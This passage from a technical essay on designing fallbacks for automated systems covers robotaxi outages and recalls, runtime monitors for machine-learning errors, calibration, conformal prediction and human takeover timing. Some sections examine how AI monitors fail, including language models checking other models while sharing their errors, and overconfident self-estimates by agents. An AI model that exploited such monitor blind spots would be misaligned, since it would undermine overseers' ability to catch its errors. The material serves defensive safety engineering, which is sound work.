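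The choice to stop in place caused trouble in Wuhan. Around 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service began to stop in the road. Police counted more than 100, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some stood in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out, and Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports of people trapped for nearly two hours. One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came.

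Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system failure". A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), reports several rear-end collisions and attributes the stoppage to a rule that made the cars stop in place when they lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform. That would fit with customer service telling one passenger there was a network fault, but FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had still not published the cause by September.

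If the commentary is right, the designers chose a safe state that the cars could enter without a connection but could not leave without one. The cars presumably still had working brakes, steering and cameras, and could have driven to an exit at low speed. A draft national standard that China completed in June would rule out that kind of design. According to 凤凰网科技, it requires a car to carry out a reasonable strategy with its on-board systems when communications are unstable or remote help fails.

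Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed, while the Wuhan cars stayed when moving would probably have been safer. A designer can put both cases into one rule. Let *p* be the chance that a person is under or against the car, *M* the harm that moving would do to that person, and *S* the expected harm from staying in the lane. If an ordinary pull-over carries little other risk, the car should move only when

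*p* × *M* < *S*

With invented numbers, if *M* is 1,000 and *S* is 1 for a stop on a quiet street, the car may move only if *p* is below one in 1,000. On an elevated ring road, *S* might be 20, which raises the threshold to one in 50. After hitting something it could not classify, a car can rarely be that sure nobody is underneath, so it should stay where it is and call for help. A car that has only lost its phone signal has no reason to suspect a person is underneath, so it should leave the fast lane.

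The way a car stops matters as well. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites a TechCrunch investigation that found sudden braking was the most common cause of injury among people testing driverless cars. Zoox contractors told TechCrunch that the software sometimes shut down and stopped the car abruptly. A hard stop may be worth the risk of injury to avoid a collision, but it's a poor response to a software restart.

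### Redrawing the limits after an event

No designer will list every hazard in advance, so there needs to be a procedure for changing operating limits quickly. Three recalls in 2026 show how important it is to find which step failed.

On 20 April an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept it away, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The car had already detected the hazard, so better sensors would not have helped. It needed a rule that reliably made it stop in response. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its operating limits the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 affected cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This was a sensible temporary measure because it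 relied on warning signs that appear before a car reaches the water. It evidently did not solve the whole problem, since cars were still entering flooded streets in May, when Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas for that reason, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

On 20 June an empty Zoox car drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene that nobody had marked off with cones. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed under the guidance of a remote employee. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as software that might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires, and on 15 July it released new software to the 105 affected cars. It had found no other event of this kind. Firefighters put out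 cones only after the car had left, so a car that relies on cones to recognise an emergency may reach the scene before they are in place.

Waymo's cars had trouble both detecting freeway roadworks and responding to them, and the problem recurred after the repair. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The new software slowed the car when it detected a possible construction zone. That is a good response to an uncertain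 sign, because slowing down unnecessarily does little harm.

The closed-lane incidents continued. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break, in which patrol cars zigzag across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind them (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*). No map could have included this limit, because the police were creating it on the spot.

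On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall over closed lanes, which Rivers says covered 4,488 vehicles. The permanent remedy was still in development.

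None of the eleven closed-lane incidents injured anyone, but eleven are too few to show that entering roadworks is safe. If each one carried a 24 percent chance of injury, independently of the others, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of no injuries in all eleven. Waymo could also point to its claim of 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but an average over millions of miles is weak evidence about safety in roadworks. The DMV also had to consider the failed repair in June.

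A ban on freeways is a crude limit that also rules out many trips the cars could make safely. But a car can tell from its map whether a road is a freeway, whereas it could not reliably recognise a closed lane. Baidu made a similar choice when Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August. FintecDaily reports that the service reopened in suburban districts, away from the busiest roads.

Widening the limits again should require more evidence than narrowing them. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lets them back on freeways. A designer can write such a condition into the procedure beforehand, so that the decision does not depend on pressure to resume service.

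### A worked example for hospital triage

Suppose an emergency department uses a model to propose one of five urgency levels for each arriving patient, based on age, symptoms and vital signs. The example and its numbers are invented, and clinicians would have to set the real limits. The main hazard is that a seriously ill patient waits too long. Switching the model off does not remove this hazard, because patients keep arriving. Keeping a patient's last urgency level is also risky, because the patient may have got worse since then.

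The fallback is manual triage, and as in Simplex, it has to start while it can still succeed. Two nurses who need five minutes per patient can assess six patients in 15 minutes. If patients can wait at most 15 minutes for a completed assessment, the switch has to happen while no more than six are waiting. With nine in the queue, the last assessment would finish after 25 minutes. The nurses can keep up with at most 24 new arrivals an hour.

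| Limit | Observable sign | Safe state | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults only | Date of birth is missing or shows a patient under 18 | Patient in the nurses' queue, with no score on display | Software withholds the score; a nurse assesses |
| Vital signs complete and under 15 minutes old | Blank field or old timestamp | Patient provisionally ranked as urgent | Software raises the rank; a nurse repeats the measurements |
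| No low score for a patient with dangerous vital signs | A fixed rule, such as very low blood oxygen, contradicts the model | Patient at the highest urgency until a clinician decides | Software raises the rank; a senior nurse or doctor reviews |
| Model replies within 30 seconds | Timer on the nurse's own workstation | Whole department on manual triage | Workstation opens the manual form; both nurses assess |
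| At most six patients awaiting a first assessment | Count of the queue | Extra staff at work and the queue back to six or fewer | Nurse in charge calls in staff |
| Ordinary mix of patients | Hospital declares a major incident | Model off and the major-incident procedure in force | Incident lead switches the model off |

The fixed rule in the third row can raise a patient's urgency but never lower it, so an error in the rule wastes staff time but does not send a sick patient to the back of the queue. The timer runs on the workstation because a timer on the hospital's server could fail together with the model. Most of the other rows send work to the same two nurses, so those fallbacks work only if the nurses' queue stays within its limit. A network failure on a busy evening could put every patient in that queue at once, much as the San Francisco blackout sent Waymo's remote staff a surge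 of requests.

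## Detect that the system cannot cope

A fallback or a takeover request can start only after something detects a problem. A component may have failed, as when a camera goes dark. The system may have left its operating limits, as when a driverless car that isn't designed for snow drives into it. Or the model may be wrong about an input even though every component works and the system is within its limits, as when a car on a dry road fails to detect a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van.

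Engineers have long experience detecting component faults. A watchdog timer raises an alarm when a computer stops sending its regular signal, range checks reject impossible readings, and comparing duplicate sensors reveals one that has drifted.

When a car crosses an operating limit, the signal chosen to monitor that limit should cross its threshold. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) separates classifying a condition, such as heavy rain, from comparing it with the permitted conditions, and an error in either step can make the system miss the crossed limit. The car may then seem to drive normally, but according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), nothing guarantees that it can still carry out its emergency manoeuvre. If a part fails at that point, the car may be unable to stop safely.

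Model errors are the hardest to detect, because a wrong output can look just like a right one. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested how much different monitors help. Their model locates the runway in a picture taken during landing, and it was wrong on 20 percent of 2,212 simulated test images. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the operating limits. Another checked whether the image had unusual brightness, saturation or detail compared with the training images. A third checked whether the model's internal values differed from those it produces when it is right.

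Each monitor caught only 20 to 23 percent of the errors. Together, the three caught 48 percent, so they mostly caught different errors. But they also rejected images the model had got right, and these false alarms made up 31 percent of all images. Dario and colleagues consider that too many images to lose in a safety-critical system.

### Confidence and calibration

The cheapest warning sign is the model's own confidence. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, usually gives each class *k* a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The confidence score for an input *x* is the highest of them:

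confidence(*x*) = maxₖ *p*(*k* | *x*)

The system can then withhold any answer whose confidence is below some threshold. A threshold of 90 percent means what it appears to mean only if the model is calibrated, that is, if answers with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. To measure this, evaluators sort *N* answers into bands by confidence. For each band *j* they count the answers *nⱼ* and compare the average confidence *cⱼ* with the share of right answers *aⱼ*:

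expected calibration error = Σⱼ (*nⱼ* / *N*) × |*aⱼ* − *cⱼ*|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 percent confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers with 60 percent confidence, of which 24 are right. (These numbers are invented.) It is 10 points too confident in the higher band and exactly right in the lower one, so its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The result depends on how the evaluators draw the bands. The Brier score avoids that by averaging the squared error of each answer, where *pᵢ* is the stated probability and *yᵢ* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

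Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σᵢ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Good calibration alone does not make a good detector. A triage model that is correct for 80 percent of patients and reports 80 percent confidence for every patient has zero calibration error, but its confidence does not help identify the patients it got wrong. A useful detector must score wrong answers differently from right ones. Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen failure as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen success. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5.

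A model's confidence score can be badly misleading on unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. Shown a picture of an aeroplane, it still has to divide its confidence between cat and dog. If the aeroplane has a feature that separates dogs from cats, the model may label it a dog with high confidence. A blurred picture of a cat may get low confidence even though the model was trained on cats. The designer wants to know whether any known label fits, but the score measures doubt about which one fits best.

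A missed object is even harder to catch, since it may have no confidence score at all. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) studied software that finds road users in laser scans from NuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes. In 15 percent of the 6,019 test frames, the software missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead of the car. Using low confidence to flag these frames gave an AUROC of 0.436, which is worse than chance. This is probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects overall, so at least one of the others gets a high score.

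### Disagreement and distance

Another approach is to run several models and see whether they agree. Suppose *M* models each give a set of class probabilities *pₘ*, and *p̄* is their average. Entropy, written *H*, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. One common measure of disagreement is

disagreement = *H*(*p̄*) − (1 / *M*) × Σₘ *H*(*pₘ*)

If one model assigns a 100% probability that a picture shows a cat and another assigns a 100% probability that it shows a dog, their average prediction is split evenly and has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit. If both models are split evenly between cat and dog, the disagreement is 0 because their predictions are the same. The measure can therefore distinguish a picture that is ambiguous to every model from one on which the models have learned different things.

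Comparing models can miss a problem when they all make the same mistake. Models trained on the same pictures of cats and dogs may all call an aeroplane a dog, and Li and colleagues find that combining models does not solve the underlying problem. Using different kinds of model should help. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor for automated vehicles that compares different kinds of perception model and flags inconsistencies between them. The monitor worked in a first test, which was purely qualitative and did not include switching to a fallback.

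A designer can also measure how far an input lies from the training data. Comparing raw images pixel by pixel is of little use, so most methods compare features, the numbers a model computes internally just before its answer. Let *z* be the features of the new input, *μₖ* the average features of class *k*, and *S* the covariance matrix, which describes how the features normally vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

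*d*(*x*) = minₖ (*z* − *μₖ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*z* − *μₖ*)

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data hardly vary. A simpler method takes the average distance to the nearest training examples. Yatbaz and colleagues tried this with the 50 nearest good frames and got an AUROC of 0.617. Their own monitor, which they trained to recognise misses from a short sequence of the software's internal values, reached 0.704.

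Distance-based detection fails when the model has never learned the features that would distinguish a new input from its training data. Li and colleagues trained a model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The model's features for dogs overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. A detector can also make the opposite mistake and reject an input that looks unusual but the model handles well.

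The choice of method also depends on the kind of data. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) tested nine detectors on natural photographs and on microscope images of bowel tissue, using the same underlying image model. A detector based on how well an image matches the name of a class had an AUROC of 0.977 on one set of photographs but 0.312 on one set of tissue images, where it tended to rate familiar tissue as stranger than unfamiliar tissue. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.931 on the same photographs and 0.796 on the same tissue images. On tissue from an unrelated source, none of the detectors did much better than chance. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) also finds that the best detector depends on the kind of data, and that the Mahalanobis distance loses its advantage on broad collections of images.

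A high score on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work in a particular hospital. Wisell and Sekeh got much better results after testing the detectors on labelled examples from where they would be used and ignoring detectors that did no better than chance. On one tissue set, as few as 50 examples were enough to rule out the four misleading detectors. Their system also uses language models to choose which detector to run next, but choosing at random with the same weights worked equally well, so the improvement came from the local test.

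### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. A developer starts with a trained model and *n* labelled cases that it has not seen. For each case, the developer computes a score *s*(*x*, *y*) that is high when the true answer *y* fits the model's output badly, for example 1 minus the probability the model gave to *y*. If the sets may miss the right answer in a share *α* of cases, the developer sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up, as the threshold *τ*. For a new input, the set contains every answer that fits well enough:

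*C*(*x*) = {*y* : *s*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *τ*}

*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the guarantee, known as coverage, whose upper bound requires that no two scores are equal:

1 − *α* ≤ *P*(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≤ 1 − *α* + 1 / (*n* + 1)

With 99 labelled cases and *α* = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th score and the sets will contain the right answer between 90 and 91 percent of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although the sets will then be large. For the triage model, a set with only "urgent" is a usable answer, but if the set contains four of the five urgency levels, a nurse should assess the patient.

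The guarantee depends on the assumption that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that if someone shuffled the new case in among the labelled ones, nobody could tell statistically which one was new. A new scanner, a new disease or a different mix of patients can break this assumption.

A change in the mix of cases matters because the guarantee is an average over all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sets contain the right answer for 94 percent of routine patients and 54 percent of complicated ones. If one patient in ten is complicated, overall coverage is 90 percent. If a flu wave raises their share to half, coverage falls to 74 percent, even though the model performs as before on each group. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates the effect by changing the mix of classes in a set of medical images, and recommends collecting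 new labelled cases for each setting.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) tested models on data from the pandemic. Lee trained them for eight supply-chain tasks on records from before February 2020, set the thresholds with records from the next few months, and tested the models on later records. The target was 90 percent coverage, but average coverage fell to between 12 and 22 percent on three tasks. It ended between 73 and 87 percent on four others and stayed at 99.9 percent on the last. The models that failed worst tended to depend heavily on a single piece of information, such as a document number that rarely recurred in the new records.

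Standard statistical tests for a change in the data raised an alarm on all eight tasks, so an operator could not use them to identify which models had become useless. The size of the sets gave no warning either, because on the tasks that failed badly, the sets shrank while the models became confidently wrong. A rule that refers cases with large sets to a person would have referred fewer cases just when people were most needed. Lee also tried a method that adapts the threshold as the true answers come in. It restored much of the coverage, but on one task with 459 possible answers, the sets grew to include at least 74 percent of them.

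Methods that try to predict a model's accuracy on changed data have a similar weakness. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten of these methods on 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. The methods work for some changes, such as artificial blur or noise, but not reliably for the more complicated changes that occur in practice.

### Language models' confidence in their own answers

A user can ask a large language model how likely its answer is to be right. The replies contain some information, but they are usually too optimistic. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88 percent, but they were right 79 percent of the time. The gap was widest on hard questions. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, their average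 confidence was 34 percent, while the true chance of being right was below 10 percent. On easy questions, many models were not confident enough.

Newer models can do much better, though not all of them do. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random among four options and always reporting 25 percent confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer who took the test. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer models at the time, came last with 0.367.

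Open research problems are a harder test, because a model cannot have already learned the answers. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least an even chance of settling. The researchers dropped 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the wording was faulty. The model estimated its chance of settling each of the remaining 87 at 62 percent on average, but it settled nine, or 10 percent. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.351, while an estimate of 50 percent for every problem would have scored 0.25.

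Part of that gap may come from how the list was made, since selecting the problems a model rates most highly tends to favor those it has overrated. The estimates were still somewhat useful for ranking. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75 percent, against 5 of the other 70, and the AUROC was 0.714. That figure is imprecise because there were only nine successes.

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, and its estimate of its chance of success would ideally become more accurate as it works. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models for a new estimate after every step of a set of software repairs. All the Claude Sonnet models they tested became more overconfident as they progressed, and only GPT-4o became much less so. An agent that is supposed to call for help when its confidence drops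 may therefore keep making mistakes without calling.

How a developer asks for the estimate also matters. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that six models assigned up to 26 percent more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers that appeared to come from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining. Training can help too. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent for estimates at each step that match the eventual outcome, and reports that this made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal in several environments.

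Even so, developers can't safely assume that low confidence will pick out the right cases for a person to review. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that on one narrow task, identifying which answer a 17-year-old had written, the confidence of five out of six models was either unrelated to being right or higher when the model was wrong. In the latter case, reviewing the low-confidence answers would mean checking the better ones and letting the worse ones through. A developer who wants to use a language model's confidence should first test it on the actual task, and then treat it as a rough ranking rather than take the percentages literally.

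### When nearly every alarm is false

Even a good detector can produce a flood of false alarms if real trouble is rare. Suppose, in an invented example, that 1 input in 10,000 is beyond the system. The detector catches 95 percent of these and gives a false alarm on 5 percent of the rest. A million inputs then divide as follows:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the system | 95 | 5 | 100 |
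| Within its abilities | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |

There are 50,090 alarms, of which 95 are real, or about 1 in 527. In general, if *r* is the share of inputs beyond the system, *d* the share of these that the detector catches and *f* the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

When *r* is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on *f*, the false alarm rate. Catching 100 percent of real cases instead of 95 would hardly change that share. For half the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 10,500.

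If the system handles 10,000 inputs an hour, the person monitoring it receives an alarm about every seven seconds and a real one about once an hour. Checking each alarm for one minute would take nearly nine hours for every real case. Someone who dismisses every alarm without looking will be right 526 times out of 527, and will see little evidence that this is a bad habit until they miss one that matters. Calling that person careless would be unfair, because nobody could do this task properly.

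Real detectors can have far higher false alarm rates than 5 percent. The best monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues tested could catch 95 percent of the frames with a missed road user, but at that setting it also flagged 76 percent of the frames without one. About one alarm in five would have been real, and the share was that high only because misses were common in their data. The alarm would have been on for nearly four frames in five, too often for any driver to use. Reducing the false alarm rate to 24 percent meant catching only half of the misses.

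A designer can have the system wait for several suspicious inputs in a row before raising an alarm, but this leaves less time to respond. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between the delay in detecting a change and the average time between false alarms. The system can also respond to a doubtful alarm with a mild automatic action, such as slowing down, and call the person only when the evidence is stronger.

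That evidence can come from a second detector that checks only the inputs flagged by the first. In the invented example, a second detector with the same error rates would leave about 2,500 false alarms and 90 real ones, so 1 alarm in 29 would be real. This assumes the two detectors make mistakes independently. If the second repeated half of the first's false alarms, only 1 in 278 would be real.

### Monitors that fail with the system

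Independence matters even more for the failures that a monitor misses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system makes a dangerous error on 1 trip in 100 and the monitor misses 1 such error in 20. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the cause of the error, a dangerous error gets through on 1 trip in 2,000. Now suppose that a dirty lens also disables both the system and the monitor on 1 trip in 1,000. Undetected errors rise to about 1 trip in 670, and even an otherwise perfect monitor could not bring them below 1 in 1,000. Money would be better spent on a second camera, or a sensor that detects dirt on the lens, than on a better monitor.

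Some monitors depend on the model's internal values as well as on the same camera. The runway monitor that used these values had caught a fifth of the errors on normal images. Dario and colleagues then added heavy noise to the images, which made the model wrong on 82 percent of them. The same monitor caught only 6 percent of the errors, because the noise had also disturbed the values it relied on. The simpler monitor, which measured brightness, saturation and detail in the image itself, caught all the errors. But it also rejected nearly every image with mild noise, when the model was still right on 68 percent of the images.

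A system and its monitor can fail together if they share training data, just as they can if they share a sensor. If neither has learned from pictures of overturned lorries, both may mistake a lorry's white roof for open sky, however many cameras the car has. A monitor that learns from data also needs separate evidence that it works. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) leaves such monitors out of its method because each would need its own operating limits.

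Developers increasingly use one language model to check another, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. A more capable checker may therefore be less independent than a weaker one.

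Buying the checker from another company may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that language models judging the quality of answers share errors about as much across providers as within one. That differs from the earlier finding about developers, perhaps because judging answers is a different task from answering questions. Even using a different type of model may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and models built specially for grading tend to be wrong on the same cases, though some of this overlap may reflect disagreement among the human graders who set the standard.

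A developer can measure how often the monitor and the system fail on the same cases by collecting the system's errors and counting how many the monitor caught for each cause. A monitor that is right on 99 percent of all cases may still miss most of these errors, because they are a small share of the total. If the monitor catches few errors from one cause, a check that uses a different physical signal is more promising than another model that uses the same image. For instance, if a camera-based model classifies an icy road as dry, a sensor that measures wheel slip can reveal the ice.

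## Decide whether a person or an automatic fallback should act

Once a detector has raised an alarm, either a person or an automatic fallback has to respond. A person counts as a backstop only if they have enough time to act and involving them leads to a better expected result than the alternative, which may be an automatic fallback or letting the system carry on. Time should be checked first, because even someone with good judgement can't help if they act too late.

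### The time test

A person has to notice the signal, understand the situation, decide what to do and do it, and then the action has to take effect. The designer adds up the time each step takes and compares the total with the time budget.

Suppose a car is travelling at 110 km/h, or 30.6 metres per second, when its sensors first detect an obstacle 250 metres ahead. The car will reach the obstacle in 8.2 seconds, so a takeover request that gives the driver 10 seconds, the period in UN vehicle rules, would run out after the collision. The driver has even less than 8.2 seconds to respond, because the car needs about 93 metres to stop at a deceleration of 5 m/s². Braking has to start within the first 157 metres, which the car covers in 5.1 seconds. If the car brakes by itself as soon as it detects the obstacle, it stops with about 157 metres to spare. The car must therefore brake itself, and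 it can issue a takeover request afterwards.

The designer should use a high percentile of the total response time, such as the time within which 95 or 99 percent of people have finished, because an average can hide late responses. Suppose that 80 of 100 drivers in a simulator take 4 seconds to respond, while the other 20, who were looking at their phones, take 11. The average is 5.4 seconds, but if the time budget is 8 seconds, one driver in five is too late. The right percentile depends on how often people have to take over and how bad a late response would be. If a car requests a takeover on one trip in 1,000, designing for the 95th percentile still allows one late takeover in 20,000 trips.

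Timing the whole response is also better than adding up percentiles for each stage. If the delays are unrelated, few people will be slow at every stage, so the sum will be too pessimistic. But the delays may be related, since a drowsy person may well be slow at every stage.

### How nuclear regulators count on operators

Nuclear regulators have argued since the 1970s about when a safety analysis may rely on an operator to act. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to start automatically for any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, adds that no one should need to intervene for about 30 minutes after operators learn that the safety system is needed. Western European regulators have a similar rule for reactors but count the time from the event itself. Guidance from the International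 Atomic Energy Agency gives example times of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

ONR states that the 30 minutes do not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The rule is based on the assumption that people are most likely to make mistakes right after an event begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet know what is happening. It makes designers build automatic systems large enough to keep the plant safe while operators work out what is wrong.

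In an example with invented numbers, an alarm sounds at minute 0, and the crew must have a pump running by minute 50 for the plant to reach a safe condition. Analysts cautiously estimate that the crew will diagnose the fault and be ready to act by minute 12, but in the safety case they can't assume that the crew acts before minute 30. If starting the pump takes 8 minutes, the crew finishes at minute 38, with 12 minutes to spare. If the deadline were minute 35, the action would fail the test, even though the analysts expect the crew to finish by minute 20. If the crew needed 40 minutes to get ready, the analysts would have to assume a start at minute 40, because the 30 minutes is only a minimum.

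ONR accepts shorter reaction times where the task is simple. A crane driver is already controlling the load, can recognise the few possible faults, and responds to all of them by stopping the crane, so ONR may accept that the driver will react to an alarm in less than 30 minutes. A standby driver reading a book meets few of these conditions, since they are not engaged in the task and may have to choose between braking and steering.

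Operators may start a safety system early, but they should not be able to switch it off while a protection signal is still active. On the 737 MAX, by contrast, the automation (MCAS) should have stopped when the pilots overruled it, because it could act on one faulty sensor. A designer who wants to stop people from overruling a system first has to show that its signal is much more reliable than that.

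In the United States, the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 covers the same question. Its 1994 edition set minimum times that a plant's design had to provide before analysts could count on an operator's action, according to GlobalSpec, which sells standards. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), sets out how to calculate, validate and track such time limits. The society lists it as reaffirmed in October 2024. In a letter on the *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), said it had earlier opposed relying on the 1994 edition because the technical basis was not available for review.

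The NRC has objected when plants replaced automatic actions with human ones too casually. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes the Salem plant in New Jersey, where operators had to switch the emergency cooling system to a different water supply after a leak. A 1996 change to the procedure gave operators less time, which the plant assumed would be 11.3 minutes after a small leak. The NRC found too little evidence that crews could make the switch in time in the worst case, when a particular valve failed to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the timing tests left it out. The analysis also left out plausible operator mistakes. The same notice cites a rule from the standard's 1984 edition that operators may perform a safety action only if one wrong manipulation would not take the plant beyond its design requirements.

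A successful demonstration may not be enough to justify relying on a person either. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), which covers fires in nuclear plants, distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action that a crew completes in one attempt out of three is feasible, but a reliable action must work repeatedly, with different crews and under varying conditions. The NRC therefore wants extra time allowed for things a drill may leave out, such as smoke, a locked door, a stiff handwheel or a failed first attempt.

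Time pressure affects how well people act, as well as whether they finish. For a 1982 cost estimate, NRC's *Item B-17* assumed that automatic safety controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators fail about once in 100 under high stress and once in 1,000 later on. These were rough assumptions, and the NRC eventually closed the issue without new requirements because it judged that better training and emergency procedures had resolved the concern. But on those figures, giving an urgent action to a person instead of a machine would make failure 100 times as likely. It makes more sense to let the machine act first and have the person check that it has worked.

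### The result test

For the second test, a designer can use a rule that C. K. Chow developed for character recognition in papers from 1957 and 1970, both cited in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023). The rule determines when a machine should reject an input rather than guess, and the same reasoning shows when it should pass a decision to a person.

For a given input, let *m* be the probability that the model is wrong and *h* the probability that the person is wrong. An error costs *C*, whoever makes it, and asking costs *c*, which includes the person's time and any harm from the delay. The expected costs are

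- *mC* if the model decides
- *hC* + *c* if the person decides

The system should defer when the first is greater than the second. Dividing by *C* gives

*m* > *h* + *c* / *C*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an error carries a penalty of 100, asking a person carries a penalty of 2, and the person is wrong 3 percent of the time. The system should then defer to the person whenever the model's error probability is above 5 percent. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains that Chow's rule is the special case where whoever receives the input always answers correctly. Under that assumption, the threshold would be 2 percent, and the system would also ask about cases with an error probability between 2 and 5 percent, which the model should have kept.

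The calculation must use the person's error rate on the cases they will receive. These tend to be hard, so a specialist who is wrong on about 3 percent of all cases may be wrong on about 10 percent of those the model passes on, which raises the threshold from 5 percent to 12. A designer who kept it at 5 percent would, for example, defer cases on which the model is wrong 7 percent of the time. The average loss on each would be 12 instead of 7, so the arrangement would do worse on these cases than the model alone while appearing more cautious.

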